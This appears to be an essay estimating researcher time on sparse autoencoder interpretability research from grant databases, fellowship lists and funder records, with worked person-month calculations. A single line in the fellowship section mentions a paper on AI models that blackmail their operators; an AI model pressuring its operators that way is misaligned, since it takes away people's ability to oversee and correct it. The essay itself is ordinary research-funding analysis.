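# Estimating researcher time on an AI safety research line from public records

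## What is being estimated, and from which records

Technical AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from having large unintended effects on the world. A research line is the set of papers and projects that use or develop the same method. Funders considering whether to fund more work on a line, and newcomers considering whether to join it, would like to know how many people have worked on it and for how long. No register lists this, so anyone estimating researcher time has to combine records that exist for other purposes: funders' published grants, training programmes' lists of fellows, companies' team announcements and job advertisements, dated changes in public code, and a few attempts to count the whole field.

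Gavin Leech gave the practical reason for estimating researcher time in his introduction to the 2023 Shallow Review, a yearly list of AI safety research agendas. He argued that nobody can improve how a field uses its resources without knowing how it uses them now.

### Person-months and full-time equivalents

The quantity to estimate is a sum over people. For each person who worked on the line, multiply the months they were active on it by the share of a full-time working month they gave it, then add up the results:

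person-months on the line = Σ over people (months active × share of working time on the line)

One person-month is one person working full time for one month, so a researcher's person-months on a project are the share of full-time work given to it multiplied by the number of months. NIH's *What is a “Person Month” & How Do I Calculate It?* (2026), a guide for scientists applying for US National Institutes of Health grants, uses the same calculation. In one of its examples, a researcher who gives a project 25% of a nine-month academic appointment contributes 2.25 person-months. In another, someone who gives a project 10% of a half-time job for a year contributes 0.6 person-months, not 1.2, because the share must be of a full-time month.

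A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time, or several part-timers who add up to one. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook that national statistical offices use to count research staff, defines it as the hours a person or group actually spent on research and development in some period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. An employee who spends 40% of their time on research for half the year comes to 0.2 FTE for that year. FTE is a rate of work, and multiplying it by the length of the period in months gives the amount of work in person-months, so 0.2 FTE over twelve months is 2.4 person-months.

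Suppose ten people each spend one day a week, 20% of their time, on a research line for six months. Their total effort is 10 × 6 × 0.2 = 12 person-months, the same as one person working full-time for a year. The line has 2 FTE during those six months, or 1 FTE averaged over the whole calendar year. A reader who saw a list of the ten names and assumed that each person worked on the line full-time for a year would estimate 120 person-months, ten times too many.

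A headcount depends on the counting method, even before accounting for shares of time. The OECD manual lists three methods: the number of people on a given date, the average over the year, and everyone who took part at any point in the year. If five people work on a line at any time and a new five replace them each quarter, the first two methods give 5 and the third gives 20. FTE figures also need a stated period. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* put one small theory agenda at 1 to 10 FTE, and the researcher who ran it replied in the comments that he would call it 2, averaged throughout the year.

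Errors in duration multiply with errors in the share of time people gave. If the ten people stayed for four to eight months and gave 10% to 30% of their time, the total is between 4 and 24 person-months. Uncertainty about duration accounts for a factor of two in that range and uncertainty about the share for a factor of three, and the share is usually harder to look up.

The OECD advises statisticians to check whether anyone below 0.1 FTE in a year, about 20 working days, contributed enough to belong in the totals. That makes sense for a headcount, because thirty people who each tried a method for two weeks would inflate it by thirty. They would add only about 15 person-months to a sum of researcher time, and they did do that work, so the sum can include them.

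### The example: sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers, called activations, and the individual numbers seldom mean anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite such a list as a few active features that people can try to interpret. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), an encoder turns a list *h* of *D* numbers into a much longer list *z* of *K* numbers, and a decoder rebuilds *h* from *z*. Training pushes the rebuilt list towards the original while forcing nearly all the entries of *z* to be zero, and the language model stays fixed. Since only a few entries of *z* are active for any given text, researchers have some hope that each one stands for a single thing. They check this by reading the texts that activate an entry most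 strongly, or by altering the entry and watching what the model does.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were in use before AI safety researchers adopted them. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, cites work from 2011 that trained them directly on images and got features such as edges. Safety researchers took them up in the hope that a complete, human-readable list of a model's features might one day support a guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive people. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states this hope in its conclusion.

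SAE research makes a good test case because it grew fast and then ran into trouble, all in public. Gavin Leech's 2023 edition had no separate SAE entry among its interpretability agendas. The nearest one, on reconstructing a model's algorithms from the bottom up, gave a guess of "80?" FTE across Anthropic, Apollo, DeepMind, OpenAI and some smaller organisations. The 2024 edition gave SAEs a separate heading. The *Sparse Coding* entry in the 2025 edition of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists more than forty outputs and estimates 50 to 100 FTE. The reviewers say they also searched harder each year, which explains some of that growth, but more than forty outputs in about a year is still a lot for one method.

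The same entry lists five critiques, including a post on negative results from Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team deprioritised SAE work. The critiques matter for an estimate of researcher time mainly because people leave a research line as well as join it, so multiplying the number of researchers at the peak by the line's whole lifetime would give too high a total.

An estimate can also be compared with the public figure. The 2025 edition covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025, so if 50 to 100 FTE is an average over that period, the total is 600 to 1,200 person-months. If it describes the busiest month, the total is lower.

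### Where the line stops

Before adding anything up, the estimator has to fix what counts as SAE work. The Shallow Review's own unit does not settle it. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, an agenda may hold together through similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and the same people and papers may appear under several agendas. That suits a directory. A sum needs a rule that two people could apply to the same paper and get the same answer, such as this one:

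A project belongs to the SAE line if its members train a sparse autoencoder, or a close variant, on a neural network's activations, or if its main result depends on the features of a sparse autoencoder or close variant that someone else trained.

A paper that trains SAEs on a network's activations clearly qualifies. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, listed as an output in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety entry, is one example, and the estimate counts all the time its authors spent on it, including time on versions that failed. The 2011 work on images is excluded because it trained on pictures.

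The estimate includes a paper that uses a released SAE as a tool if its main result depends on the SAE. *Do I Know This Entity?*, by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, is included because it used SAE features to study how a language model registers whether it knows about a person or thing. A paper that runs an SAE as one of several baselines is excluded because its main result would stand without that comparison. Counting whole projects overstates the time spent on the line a little, since Ferrando's group must have spent some weeks on prompts and datasets that had nothing to do with SAEs. The estimate doesn't split each paper's time because the split would be a guess and would add no information.

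Whether time spent on criticism counts depends on what the critic did. The rule leaves out essays that argue from other people's published results, because that time went into reading and writing. A critic who trains SAEs to show their faults is doing SAE research, so that time counts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, appears under both critiques and outputs in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety entry. That seems right, but a careless count would add it twice.

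Close variants are the hardest case and probably affect the total most. A transcoder has the same wide, mostly inactive middle layer as an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of part of a model from that part's input, while an SAE learns to rebuild its own input. The rule includes transcoders and crosscoders, which read several layers or several models at once. The same people often work on both SAEs and these variants, and leaving the variants out would make the estimate harder to compare with the public figure of 50 to 100 FTE, which includes them. They should still be marked separately so that readers who want the narrower line can subtract them. *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic paper built on a kind of transcoder, has 27 authors. The rule excludes methods without a trained sparse network, such as the form of matrix factorisation used to split activations in another paper the entry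 lists.

The rule includes researchers whatever their motive, so it counts a university group that trains SAEs for reasons unrelated to safety. Such a group develops the same method, and public records rarely show why someone did the work. Field-wide counts of safety researchers tend to miss these groups. Gavin Leech, for example, said he had not sought out work by ordinary labs and academics who do not frame it as alignment. A percentage that compares the SAE line with the whole safety field therefore tends to include some people in the numerator who are missing from the denominator.

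Whose hours to count is a smaller question, and the OECD manual is a sensible guide to it. The manual classifies people by the tasks they perform, not by job title, so an engineer who builds the training code for SAEs counts. It includes unpaid volunteers in total FTE, but counts support staff only when they serve the project directly. It would include an accountant who works for one research team but exclude the company's general accounts department. It also separates funded from unfunded doctoral students, partly because better evidence about who does research is lacking. An estimate of effort can ignore that distinction when an unfunded student is named on the paper.

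### What each record can supply

The formula requires four facts about each person: who they are, that they worked on this method, when they started and stopped, and what share of their time they spent on it. The table shows how much of this information a typical example of each type of record provides.

| Record | Person | Method | Start and end dates | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant record | Sometimes; often only an organisation | Sometimes, in a line or two of purpose | Usually the award date only | Rarely |
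| Fellowship project list | Yes | Usually, from the project title or mentor | Dates of the programme, not of later work | Rarely stated, though many programmes are full time |
| Company announcement | Sometimes, mostly team leads | Sometimes | Date of the announcement | No |
| Job posting | No | Sometimes | Date of the posting | For the job as a whole, not for the method |
| Code repository | Usually, as an account name | Yes | First and last change | No |
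| Field headcount | A few names at most | Only if it divides the field by method | The period it covers | Only inside a group total |

No row is complete. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a $5,000 grant to Arb Research for an updated edition of the Shallow Review. It does not show who did the work, in which months, or whether the grant paid for two weeks of one person's time or a few evenings from several people.

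The last column, share of time, is the emptiest, and it also widened the range most in the example of the ten people. Code comes closest to filling the other three columns, but a person who changes a repository every week for a year may have spent one hour a week on it or forty. An estimator mostly has to assume a range for the share and defend it.

The rows also differ in coverage, the share of people on a research line who can appear in a given record. Grant records omit staff whom a company pays from its own budget, so adding more grant databases does not help count them. Company announcements omit independent researchers who live on grants.

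Records can be combined by matching a person's name. Joseph Bloom is an author on two of the SAE papers in the Shallow Review's list. According to his own profile, he went through the 5.0 cohort of MATS, a mentored research fellowship, co-founded an organisation called Decode Research, and now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute that mainly does interpretability. The papers show which method he worked on, and the profile gives a rough order of events. Cohort dates could place some of those events in specific months. Neither source gives the fraction of his week that went to SAEs at any stage, and a team that mainly does interpretability could spend anywhere from a tenth of its time to nearly all of it on them.

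Checking names also helps catch double counting. Neel Nanda is an author on twelve of the outputs in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety entry. Allowing three person-months for each author of each paper would give him 36 person-months in a window of about twelve months. The OECD convention that nobody can exceed one FTE in a year caps him at 12. The true figure must be lower, because he is also named in the same review's *Pragmatic interpretability*, a separate agenda. Adding the two agendas' FTE figures could count him twice.

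## What grant records show about who was paid for what

A grant record is a funder's public entry for a grant, usually with the recipient, amount, date and a short purpose. Grant records are most useful for estimating the time of independent researchers and staff at small non-profits, because grants pay much of their wages. Most public entries for AI safety research come from a few philanthropic funders, which differ considerably in how much they publish.

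### What each funder publishes

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of these funders, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away Jaan Tallinn's money. Schmidt Sciences is Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation for academic science. Manifund is a website where people post projects and donors fund them in public. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, often to individuals, until its managers closed it in August 2026.

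The 2025 totals below are rough. They cover AI safety grants only.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
| SFF | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |
| LTFF | about $3 million | unknown | $43,000 over its lifetime |

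Coefficient's row covers only public grants, and nobody outside Coefficient knows the total of its non-public ones. The LTFF total is a guess, because the fund went a long time without publishing a payout report. The average LTFF grant size comes from *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which announces the LTFF's successor and reports more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million.

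The last column is a good guide to how much an entry reveals about researcher time. A $26,000 grant usually pays one person for a few months, so a name and a date give an estimator most of the information they need. A $1.8 million grant funds an organisation, and the entry seldom shows who works there or what they work on.

Funders' totals can also overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund, makes some of its grants through Manifund. Coefficient donates to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making its own grants in 2026.

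According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each Coefficient fund has a separate database with "the vast majority" of the grants it has made. Staff usually publish an entry within a few months, though they sometimes wait for the recipient to announce the grant first. They leave out a few grants where publicity could harm the recipient, and they group some similar grants into one entry. From 2012 to mid-2025, they also wrote a page for most grants, briefly summarizing the recipient's work. For newer grants, an estimator often has to guess the method from the title alone.

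Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, publishes its own list as a spreadsheet with each grant's title, organisation, topic, award date and amount. Open Philanthropy's old list had nearly the same columns. Many grants appear in both lists because Coefficient typically recommends a grant and Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund then pays it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. Anyone who merges the lists has to match titles, dates and amounts and delete the repeats.

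The LTFF was one of four funds run by EA Funds. EA Funds' *Grants Database* covers 1,591 grants from all four between 2017 and 2025, and visitors can download it or filter it by fund, date, grantee and size. Its entries are short. When EA Funds launched the database, it said in *EA Funds has a public grants database* that each entry would give the fund, a project summary, the grantee and the amount. It hoped the database would spare its managers from writing long payout reports. The LTFF still wrote a few reports after that, and they are much better for estimating time. The most useful, *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), lists grants awarded from May 2023 to April 2024 with names, months and purposes, and describes what some recipients went on to do.

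LTFF money will now appear in other funders' records. According to *Closing the LTFF*, up to three-quarters of the remaining balance will go out mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding process. The rest will seed the Transformative AI Fund, which will keep using the EA Funds database and plans to publish quarterly reports that include private grants only in the totals.

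The other funders differ mainly in how quickly they publish. Manifund can process a grant in days and makes everything public. In 2026 SFF closed its rounds between April and July and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November, so its record lags by several months. Schmidt Sciences announced its 2025 grants as a single $10 million programme and has not published a total for its 2026 call. None of these databases include government funding, such as grants from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, so an estimator has to look for it separately.

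Some sites combine several funders' data, which saves time but adds errors. *EA Grants Database* gets its updates from a script that its developer runs over the funders' public data. One early reader found Coefficient's newest grants missing, and another noticed that the smallest grants looked like parsing mistakes. The developer replied that both problems should now be fixed, but checking any entry that matters against the funder's own page is still safer.

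### From dollars to person-years

A grant amount becomes researcher time in one step:

person-years = amount × share spent on research staff ÷ full yearly cost of one researcher

The full yearly cost is what the employer pays for a researcher, including salary, taxes and benefits. Multiplying the number of person-years by twelve gives person-months.

Timaeus, a research non-profit, is a good example, although its work is not on SAEs. It uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning, to study how training data and architecture affect the way a model generalises. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records two grants totalling $1,557,000, with an award date of January 2025. If all of it paid research staff, it would fund 6.2 person-years at $250,000 per person per year, or 10.4 at $150,000.

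Both of those costs are assumptions, and we can only partly check them against public records. Zhang and colleagues list an $80,000 grant to David Udell for a year of full-time alignment research, including his computing costs, and a one-year stipend of $200,000 to John Wentworth. Stipend recipients usually pay their own taxes and insurance, so an organisation that hired the same person at the same level would probably pay more. That makes $80,000 too low for Timaeus, while $200,000 seems a reasonable middle value.

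A 2026 listing for the *Astra Fellowship*, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gives a stipend of $8,400 a month plus about $15,000 a month for computing. A year at that rate costs $100,800 for the person, or about $280,800 with computing. The larger figure can serve as the yearly cost if the share is set at 100%. Lowering the share to allow for computing as well would subtract the computing money twice.

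The share spent on research staff is harder to find. Coefficient's terms for non-university organisations typically limit indirect costs, such as rent and administration, to 15% of direct costs, which leaves 87% of a grant at that limit for direct costs (1 ÷ 1.15). The limit may not have applied to a grant for operating expenses, and direct costs also include computing, travel and staff who do no research. Two LTFF grants have a recorded split. Yuxiao Li, an independent interpretability researcher, received $45,000, of which $35,000 (78%) was a stipend and the rest was for computing. Alignment Ecosystem Development, which builds websites for the field, received $99,330 and set aside $66,000 (66%) for stipends. Two-thirds is therefore a plausible low value for Timaeus.

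The table shows the person-years that $1,557,000 buys under each pair of assumptions.

| Yearly cost of one researcher | All spent on research staff | 87% | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 13.0 |
| $150,000 | 10.4 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| $200,000 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| $250,000 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

Without the first row, the range is 4 to 10 person-years, and 6 or 7 is a fair central guess. Raising the cost per person-year from $150,000 to $250,000 cuts the estimate by 40%, and lowering the share from 100% to two-thirds cuts it by a third. A job advertisement that lists a salary would narrow the range for the cost, and a published budget would narrow the range for the share.

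The entry doesn't show when the work happened. Seven person-years could be seven people for one year or two people for three and a half. Open Philanthropy stated a term for some grants, such as $1,500,000 "over three years" to an animal advocacy group in the same list as the Timaeus entry, but for most grants the start and end dates are in award documents that the public can't see. Coefficient's terms also let recipients ask for more time, and a recipient whose award has no end date can keep spending until the money runs out. Dividing the Timaeus money among calendar years or converting it to FTE is therefore guesswork. Field-wide headcounts, some of which give a staff figure for Timaeus, are a better source for FTE.

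The grant may also be only part of Timaeus's income. Zhang and colleagues list a further $100,000 in April 2024 to raise the pay of its employees and contractors. That money went to Ashgro Inc, so a search for Timaeus in the recipient column would miss it.

### Where the entries mislead

The Timaeus grant is easy to assign because the whole organisation works on related ideas. Its title is only "operating expenses", but the summary mentions singular learning theory. A grant for general work at a larger organisation is much harder to assign. Longterm Wiki, a site that copies funders' records, lists a September 2025 grant of $28,675,000 from Coefficient to the research non-profit FAR.AI, under the title *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026). At $200,000 per researcher, that would be more than 140 person-years if all of it paid for research. Some of it is for field-building,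 and the title does not show how the rest is divided among research lines.

Some grants that look like research funding pay no salaries. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,587,634 to the University of California, Berkeley, for "Compute Resources for AI Safety Research". Applying the formula without adjusting the share would give thirteen person-years. The researchers who use the computers are presumably paid from another budget, so the estimate of researcher time from this grant should be close to zero.

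#### Pass-through recipients

A pass-through recipient is an organisation that receives a grant and hands the money to the people who do the work. AI Safety Support, a non-profit, has played this role several times:

- Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship* records $617,000 for people taking part in the Astra Fellowship, on research projects of two to three months. No fellow appears by name. At the fellowship's 2026 rates the money would cover about 73 months of stipends, or 26 months if it also paid for computing.
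- Open Philanthropy recommended $42,000 to AI Safety Support for a research group led by Jaime Sevilla that studies trends in machine learning. Sevilla, in *cv*, lists himself as director and co-founder of Epoch, a research institute, since 2022. A search for Epoch finds the $4,132,488 that Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists for its general support, but misses the $42,000.
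- The LTFF paid AI Safety Support $50,000 for six months of Jay Bailey's work on an interpretability project of Joseph Bloom's, and here the purpose does name him.

An estimator who sorted grants by recipient would wrongly conclude that AI Safety Support had a large research staff. The same error would arise with Ashgro, which received $272,800 for Apart Research, an organisation that runs research sprints, as well as the $100,000 for Timaeus. FAR AI received $2,400,000 from Open Philanthropy for several alignment projects by independent researchers whom Ethan Perez was to mentor. Those researchers might not appear on any staff list. The estimator can avoid this error by reading the purpose of every grant to these organisations and assigning the money to whoever did the work, or marking it as unassigned if there is no name.

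Conversely, one research group can receive money through several recipients. Open Philanthropy funded the InterACT Lab at Berkeley with $775,000 to the university and $59,400 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that helps university groups. Both sums supported the same lab, so an estimate should add them but count only one research group.

Money can also pass through a second funder. Open Philanthropy gave EA Funds $4,929,000 for its Infrastructure Fund to regrant. The individual grants from that money should also appear in the EA Funds database, so adding the two databases together counts the same dollars twice. It's better to keep the final grants, which are closer to the people paid, and exclude the transfer between funders.

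#### Renewals, amendments and unclear terms

When a grant is renewed, the person-months increase but the number of people doesn't. Zhang and colleagues say the LTFF had supported Logan Smith, an independent researcher, for two years with $40,000 every six months. That makes four grants and about 24 person-months from one person. Counting each grant as a person would make the headcount four times too high, but adding up the person-months would give the right total.

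Renewals are easy to overlook when the funder gives each one a separate entry. Open Philanthropy supported the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a course in machine learning engineering, several times. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program* reproduces an entry for $223,569 to the company Conjecture, which hosted the course. The entry also lists earlier support in February 2023 and a parallel grant to AI Safety Support. A later entry, in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2024)*, is for £245,895, or about $318,000, and refers to a grant of November 2023. To add up Open Philanthropy's spending on the course, a reader has to follow these references through at least three recipient names. Because the course teaches skills, little of the money paid for research time.

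Grant amounts can change after publication. Open Philanthropy updated the amount of that later grant in August 2024 and of the Astra grant in July 2024. Each entry shows only the current amount, so people who downloaded the database on different days could get different totals. An estimate should state the download date.

Even a detailed entry can be ambiguous. In May 2023 the LTFF granted $32,000 to Avery Griffin and $32,002 to Lucius Bushnaq. Both grants are described as a four-month stipend "for two people" to find formalisms for modularity in neural networks. If each grant supported one person, together they paid for 8 person-months at $8,000 each. If each supported two people, they paid for 16 person-months at $4,000 each. The first reading seems more likely, because other LTFF stipends of the time came to between $6,000 and $8,000 a month, but the second is also consistent with the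 text.

A grant's stated purpose describes a plan. Zhang and colleagues say that LTFF purposes are usually the grantee's own words from the application, occasionally changed when the scope shifted. Work can also come before the award. In October 2023 the LTFF gave Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas $14,880 each for research they had already done. Recipients also don't always spend the full amount. Gabriel Mukobi's $40,680 grant was to support nine months of a master's degree, but he finished early and did not need all of it.

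When a grant's stated purpose includes a term, the amount can help estimate the share of time it paid for. Aidan Ewart received $7,929 for six months of part-time research on language model interpretability. If we take Smith's $40,000 for six months as a full-time rate, Ewart's grant paid for about 20% of full-time work, or 1.2 person-months. That is a better starting point than a guess, though the real figure may be higher because a student might accept less per hour.

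#### Missing grants and company research

Some recipients ask for privacy. In the LTFF's report for 2023 and 2024, 25 grantees who received $790,251 in total appear without names, and another 13 who received $529,819 do not appear at all. The previous report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), left out 52 grantees who had received $1.41 million, while the fund paid out $12.16 million in the period. This suggests that the LTFF's public lists omit about a tenth of the money. An estimator can correct for this by scaling up if the private grants resemble the public ones, but they may not, since some recipients want privacy because their work is sensitive.

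Grant records also omit company research, which is a far larger gap. Zhang, the 2024 LTFF report's main author, believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers whom the fund had paid to work on SAEs. In a grant database, these people would seem to stop working on SAEs when they were hired, though they quite possibly began working on them full time at that point.

### Grants for sparse autoencoder research

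A search for SAE work has to use more than one term. In the LTFF's 2024 report, one grant purpose contains "sparse autoencoders" and another contains "sparse coding", an older name for closely related methods. On Manifund, one donor's giving history lists gifts to two projects with SAEs in the title. The list doesn't show who ran the projects, and it dates the gifts only as "over 2 years ago", which means 2024 or earlier. The amounts are what this donor gave, so the projects may have raised more.

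| Recipient | Source of the money | Amount | Purpose | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Smith | LTFF, October 2023 | $40,000 | Sparse autoencoders for automatic feature finding | 6 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | LTFF, October 2023 | $35,923 | Drafting a paper on the sparse coding project, and future research | about 5 |
| Not in the list | Manifund donor | $55,000 | Independent research to improve SAEs, 4–6 months | 4 to 8 |
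| Not in the list | Manifund donor | $11,000 | Understanding SAE features with sparse feature circuits | about 2 |

The four grants total $141,923 and roughly 17 to 21 person-months. The six months for Smith are based on the LTFF's usual stipend to him, about $6,700 a month, and the same rate gives the figures for Cunningham and the $11,000 project. The third row has a wider range because the grant's title suggests 4 to 6 months, while $55,000 would last more than 8 at Smith's rate. Either the researcher was paid more than Smith, or the money also covered computing or a second person.

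The search misses some grants that paid for SAE research. One of the report's highlighted grants gave Smith a six-month stipend to build "language model (LM) tools to aid alignment research", which a search for SAEs would miss. Yet the fund's managers list the SAE paper by Smith and his colleagues as the result of their two years of support. If both years went to SAEs, the total rises by 18 person-months, to between 35 and 39. That is an upper limit, since the stated plan was different and nobody recorded when he switched.

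Cunningham, Ewart and Smith all co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The stated purpose of Ewart's part-time grant doesn't mention a method, but the grant dates from October 2023, the month after the paper came out, so it could well have paid for related work. Counting this grant would add about one person-month.

Matching names can also pull in grants that did not fund SAE work. In June 2023 the LTFF gave Bart Bussmann $9,057 for two months to test whether technical alignment research suited him. He was later first author of the Matryoshka SAEs paper, which the Shallow Review lists among the SAE line's outputs. The grant helped him enter the field, but its purpose was to find a research direction, so the estimate should leave it out. Thomas Kwa's $75,000 grant from December 2023 comes close to counting because part of his plan was a new form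 of matrix factorisation to find interpretable features, but the rule for SAE work excludes that.

More than twenty other entries in the LTFF's report mention interpretability but not SAEs. For example, Sviatoslav Chalnev received $35,000 and later $40,000 for two six-month periods of independent interpretability research, and an anonymous grantee received $275,000 for an interpretability research platform. Any of these grants could include SAE work. To use them, an estimator has to look up what each person published in the following year and assign the months on that basis. This is slow, and it is impossible for anonymous grantees.

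Larger sums probably reached SAE research through training programmes. Open Philanthropy recommended $660,000 to MATS, the mentored fellowship that Bloom attended, for research projects in its winter 2024–25 cohort. The entry lists alignment, interpretability and governance as the programme's fields but does not give the amount for each. On Manifund, the same donor gave $16,047 for computing so that four MATS scholars could scale up a "promising new method" before a conference deadline. The record does not identify the method, and the grant paid for none of the scholars' time.

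The grants in the table add up to about 2 or 3% of the 600 to 1,200 person-months that the Shallow Review's figure for SAE research would imply for the year to November 2025. They date from earlier years, when fewer people worked on SAEs, so the percentage does not measure coverage. But the total is so small that grants naming the method cannot be the main source for an estimate, even if the search missed several times as many as it found.

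The LTFF's record of SAE grants probably also became sparser as SAE research grew. In the 2024 report, its managers said they were raising their bar for grants in mechanistic interpretability, which includes SAE research, because other funders and employers now supported that work. They described the change as mild to moderate. A fall in the number of LTFF grants for SAEs after 2024 would therefore be weak evidence that fewer people were working on them.

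## What fellowship project lists show

Fellowship lists are more complete than grant entries, which often omit either the person or the method, because a training programme runs for fixed weeks, names its fellows and places each one with a mentor whose research topic is public. If a list shows a fellow's name beside a paper on SAEs, the estimator has the person, the method and a rough start date, and can usually assume full-time work.

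The most useful lists come from MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). MATS takes in a new cohort of fellows about twice a year. Each fellow joins a stream, a group working under the same mentor or mentors.

### What MATS publishes

MATS has a web page for each cohort. Most give the number of fellows and mentors, and those for cohorts up to summer 2024 also list papers. MATS names the fellows above each paper's full author list, which helps a great deal in avoiding double counting. The other authors are often mentors or company staff, whom an estimator will also find in other records.

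| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Main programme | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 6 weeks online, 2 months in person | – |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4 weeks of training, 8 of research | 4 months |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 10 weeks | 3.5 months |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 10 weeks | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | about 80 | – | 10 weeks | 4 months |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 10 weeks | 6 to 12 months |
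| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 12 weeks | 6 to 12 months |

Two rows are less certain than the others. The winter 2024–25 row gives the 80 fellows that MATS expected while it was choosing mentors, though MATS (2025) later said that its last two programmes had supported about 80 to 90 scholars. The 2026 figures come from Longterm Wiki, which summarises MATS's page and describes the cohort as the largest so far.

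Fellowship project lists have gaps even for old cohorts. MATS still has not filled in the list of streams for summer 2024, and it names only 17 of that cohort's 40 mentors, so anyone estimating researcher time has to guess from the author lists who supervised whom.

The dates listed beside the papers are also unreliable. MATS's *Summer 2023* page dates *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* to August 2026, but the paper came out on 15 September 2023. It is better to use the cohort's dates.

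Fellowship project lists only show when a fellow started. The summer 2024 page lists a paper on AI models that blackmail their operators. The paper's abstract cites a work from 2025, so it must have been finished months after the main programme ended.

### From fellowship places to person-years

The 2026 cohort makes a simple calculation:

120 fellows × 12 weeks = 1,440 person-weeks ≈ 28 person-years, or about 330 person-months

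This estimate assumes full-time work. MATS asks fellows to spend 40 hours a week on their research and allows 20 in exceptional cases, according to its *Winter 2026* page. Some of the 40 hours go to seminars, discussion groups and presentations. If these take a tenth of the time, the total falls to 25 person-years.

The extension matters more. After the main programme, fellows can apply to continue their projects with funding and lighter supervision, and MATS says that about 75% continue for 6 to 12 months. Uptake is easy to get wrong because MATS reports it both as a share of the cohort and as a share of applicants. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Kidd and Vaughan, 2024) reports that 50 of 63 fellows applied and MATS accepted 36, which is 72% of applicants but only 57% of the cohort. MATS's more recent cohort pages give an acceptance rate of roughly 80%, which is also a share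 of applicants.

The next table applies both uptakes to the 120 fellows of summer 2026 and gives the extension's size in person-years.

| Share of cohort continuing | Fellows | If all stay 6 months | If all stay 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | about 69 | 34 | 69 |
| 75% | 90 | 45 | 90 |

Every figure for the extension is larger than the 28 person-years of the main programme. At MATS's own continuation rate of 75%, the extension is 1.6 to 3.3 times as large. Even if everyone left the extension after six months, it would be larger than the main programme as long as 46% of the fellows continued into it.

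This was not true of earlier cohorts. In winter 2023–24 the extension lasted about 16 weeks, so its 36 fellows contributed 11 person-years, compared with 12 from the 63 fellows in the main programme. Applying the 2026 ratio to older cohorts would greatly overstate their time.

The extension also moves work into the next year. It starts about two weeks after the main programme ends, so the 2026 fellows began theirs around September 2026 and will finish between spring and autumn 2027. If 90 fellows continue, they will put in about 26 person-years by the end of December and the rest in 2027.

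#### Trainees who never became fellows

Cohort sizes leave out some research time. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who mentors many of MATS's interpretability fellows, runs a training phase of about five weeks before the main programme. In winter 2023–24 he took 30 trainees, and 10 moved on. Drew and colleagues count only those 10 among the 63 fellows.

The other 20 spent three weeks on lectures and reading, some of it about SAEs, and two weeks on a research sprint in pairs. The sprint alone comes to 40 person-weeks, or about 9 person-months. No project list shows what the 20 worked on. This time is small compared with the cohort's total, but SAE work is most likely in Nanda's stream.

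#### Mentors

Mentor time adds little to the total. Drew and colleagues asked fellows how long their mentors spent communicating with them each week, and the median answer was 2 hours and the average 3. The average is the right figure here because multiplying it by the number of fellows gives total weekly mentor hours. For 120 fellows over 12 weeks, mentor time comes to 4,320 hours, or about 2 person-years, which is 7.5% of the fellows' time.

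That figure could be too low, because it leaves out the hours mentors spend reading drafts on their own, or too high, because it counts a group meeting once for every fellow who attends.

Most mentors also have jobs elsewhere. In a separate survey of mentors, 74% of respondents said mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing outside MATS. If an estimate already counts a mentor as full-time on SAEs at a company, it should not also add their mentoring hours.

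#### Other programmes

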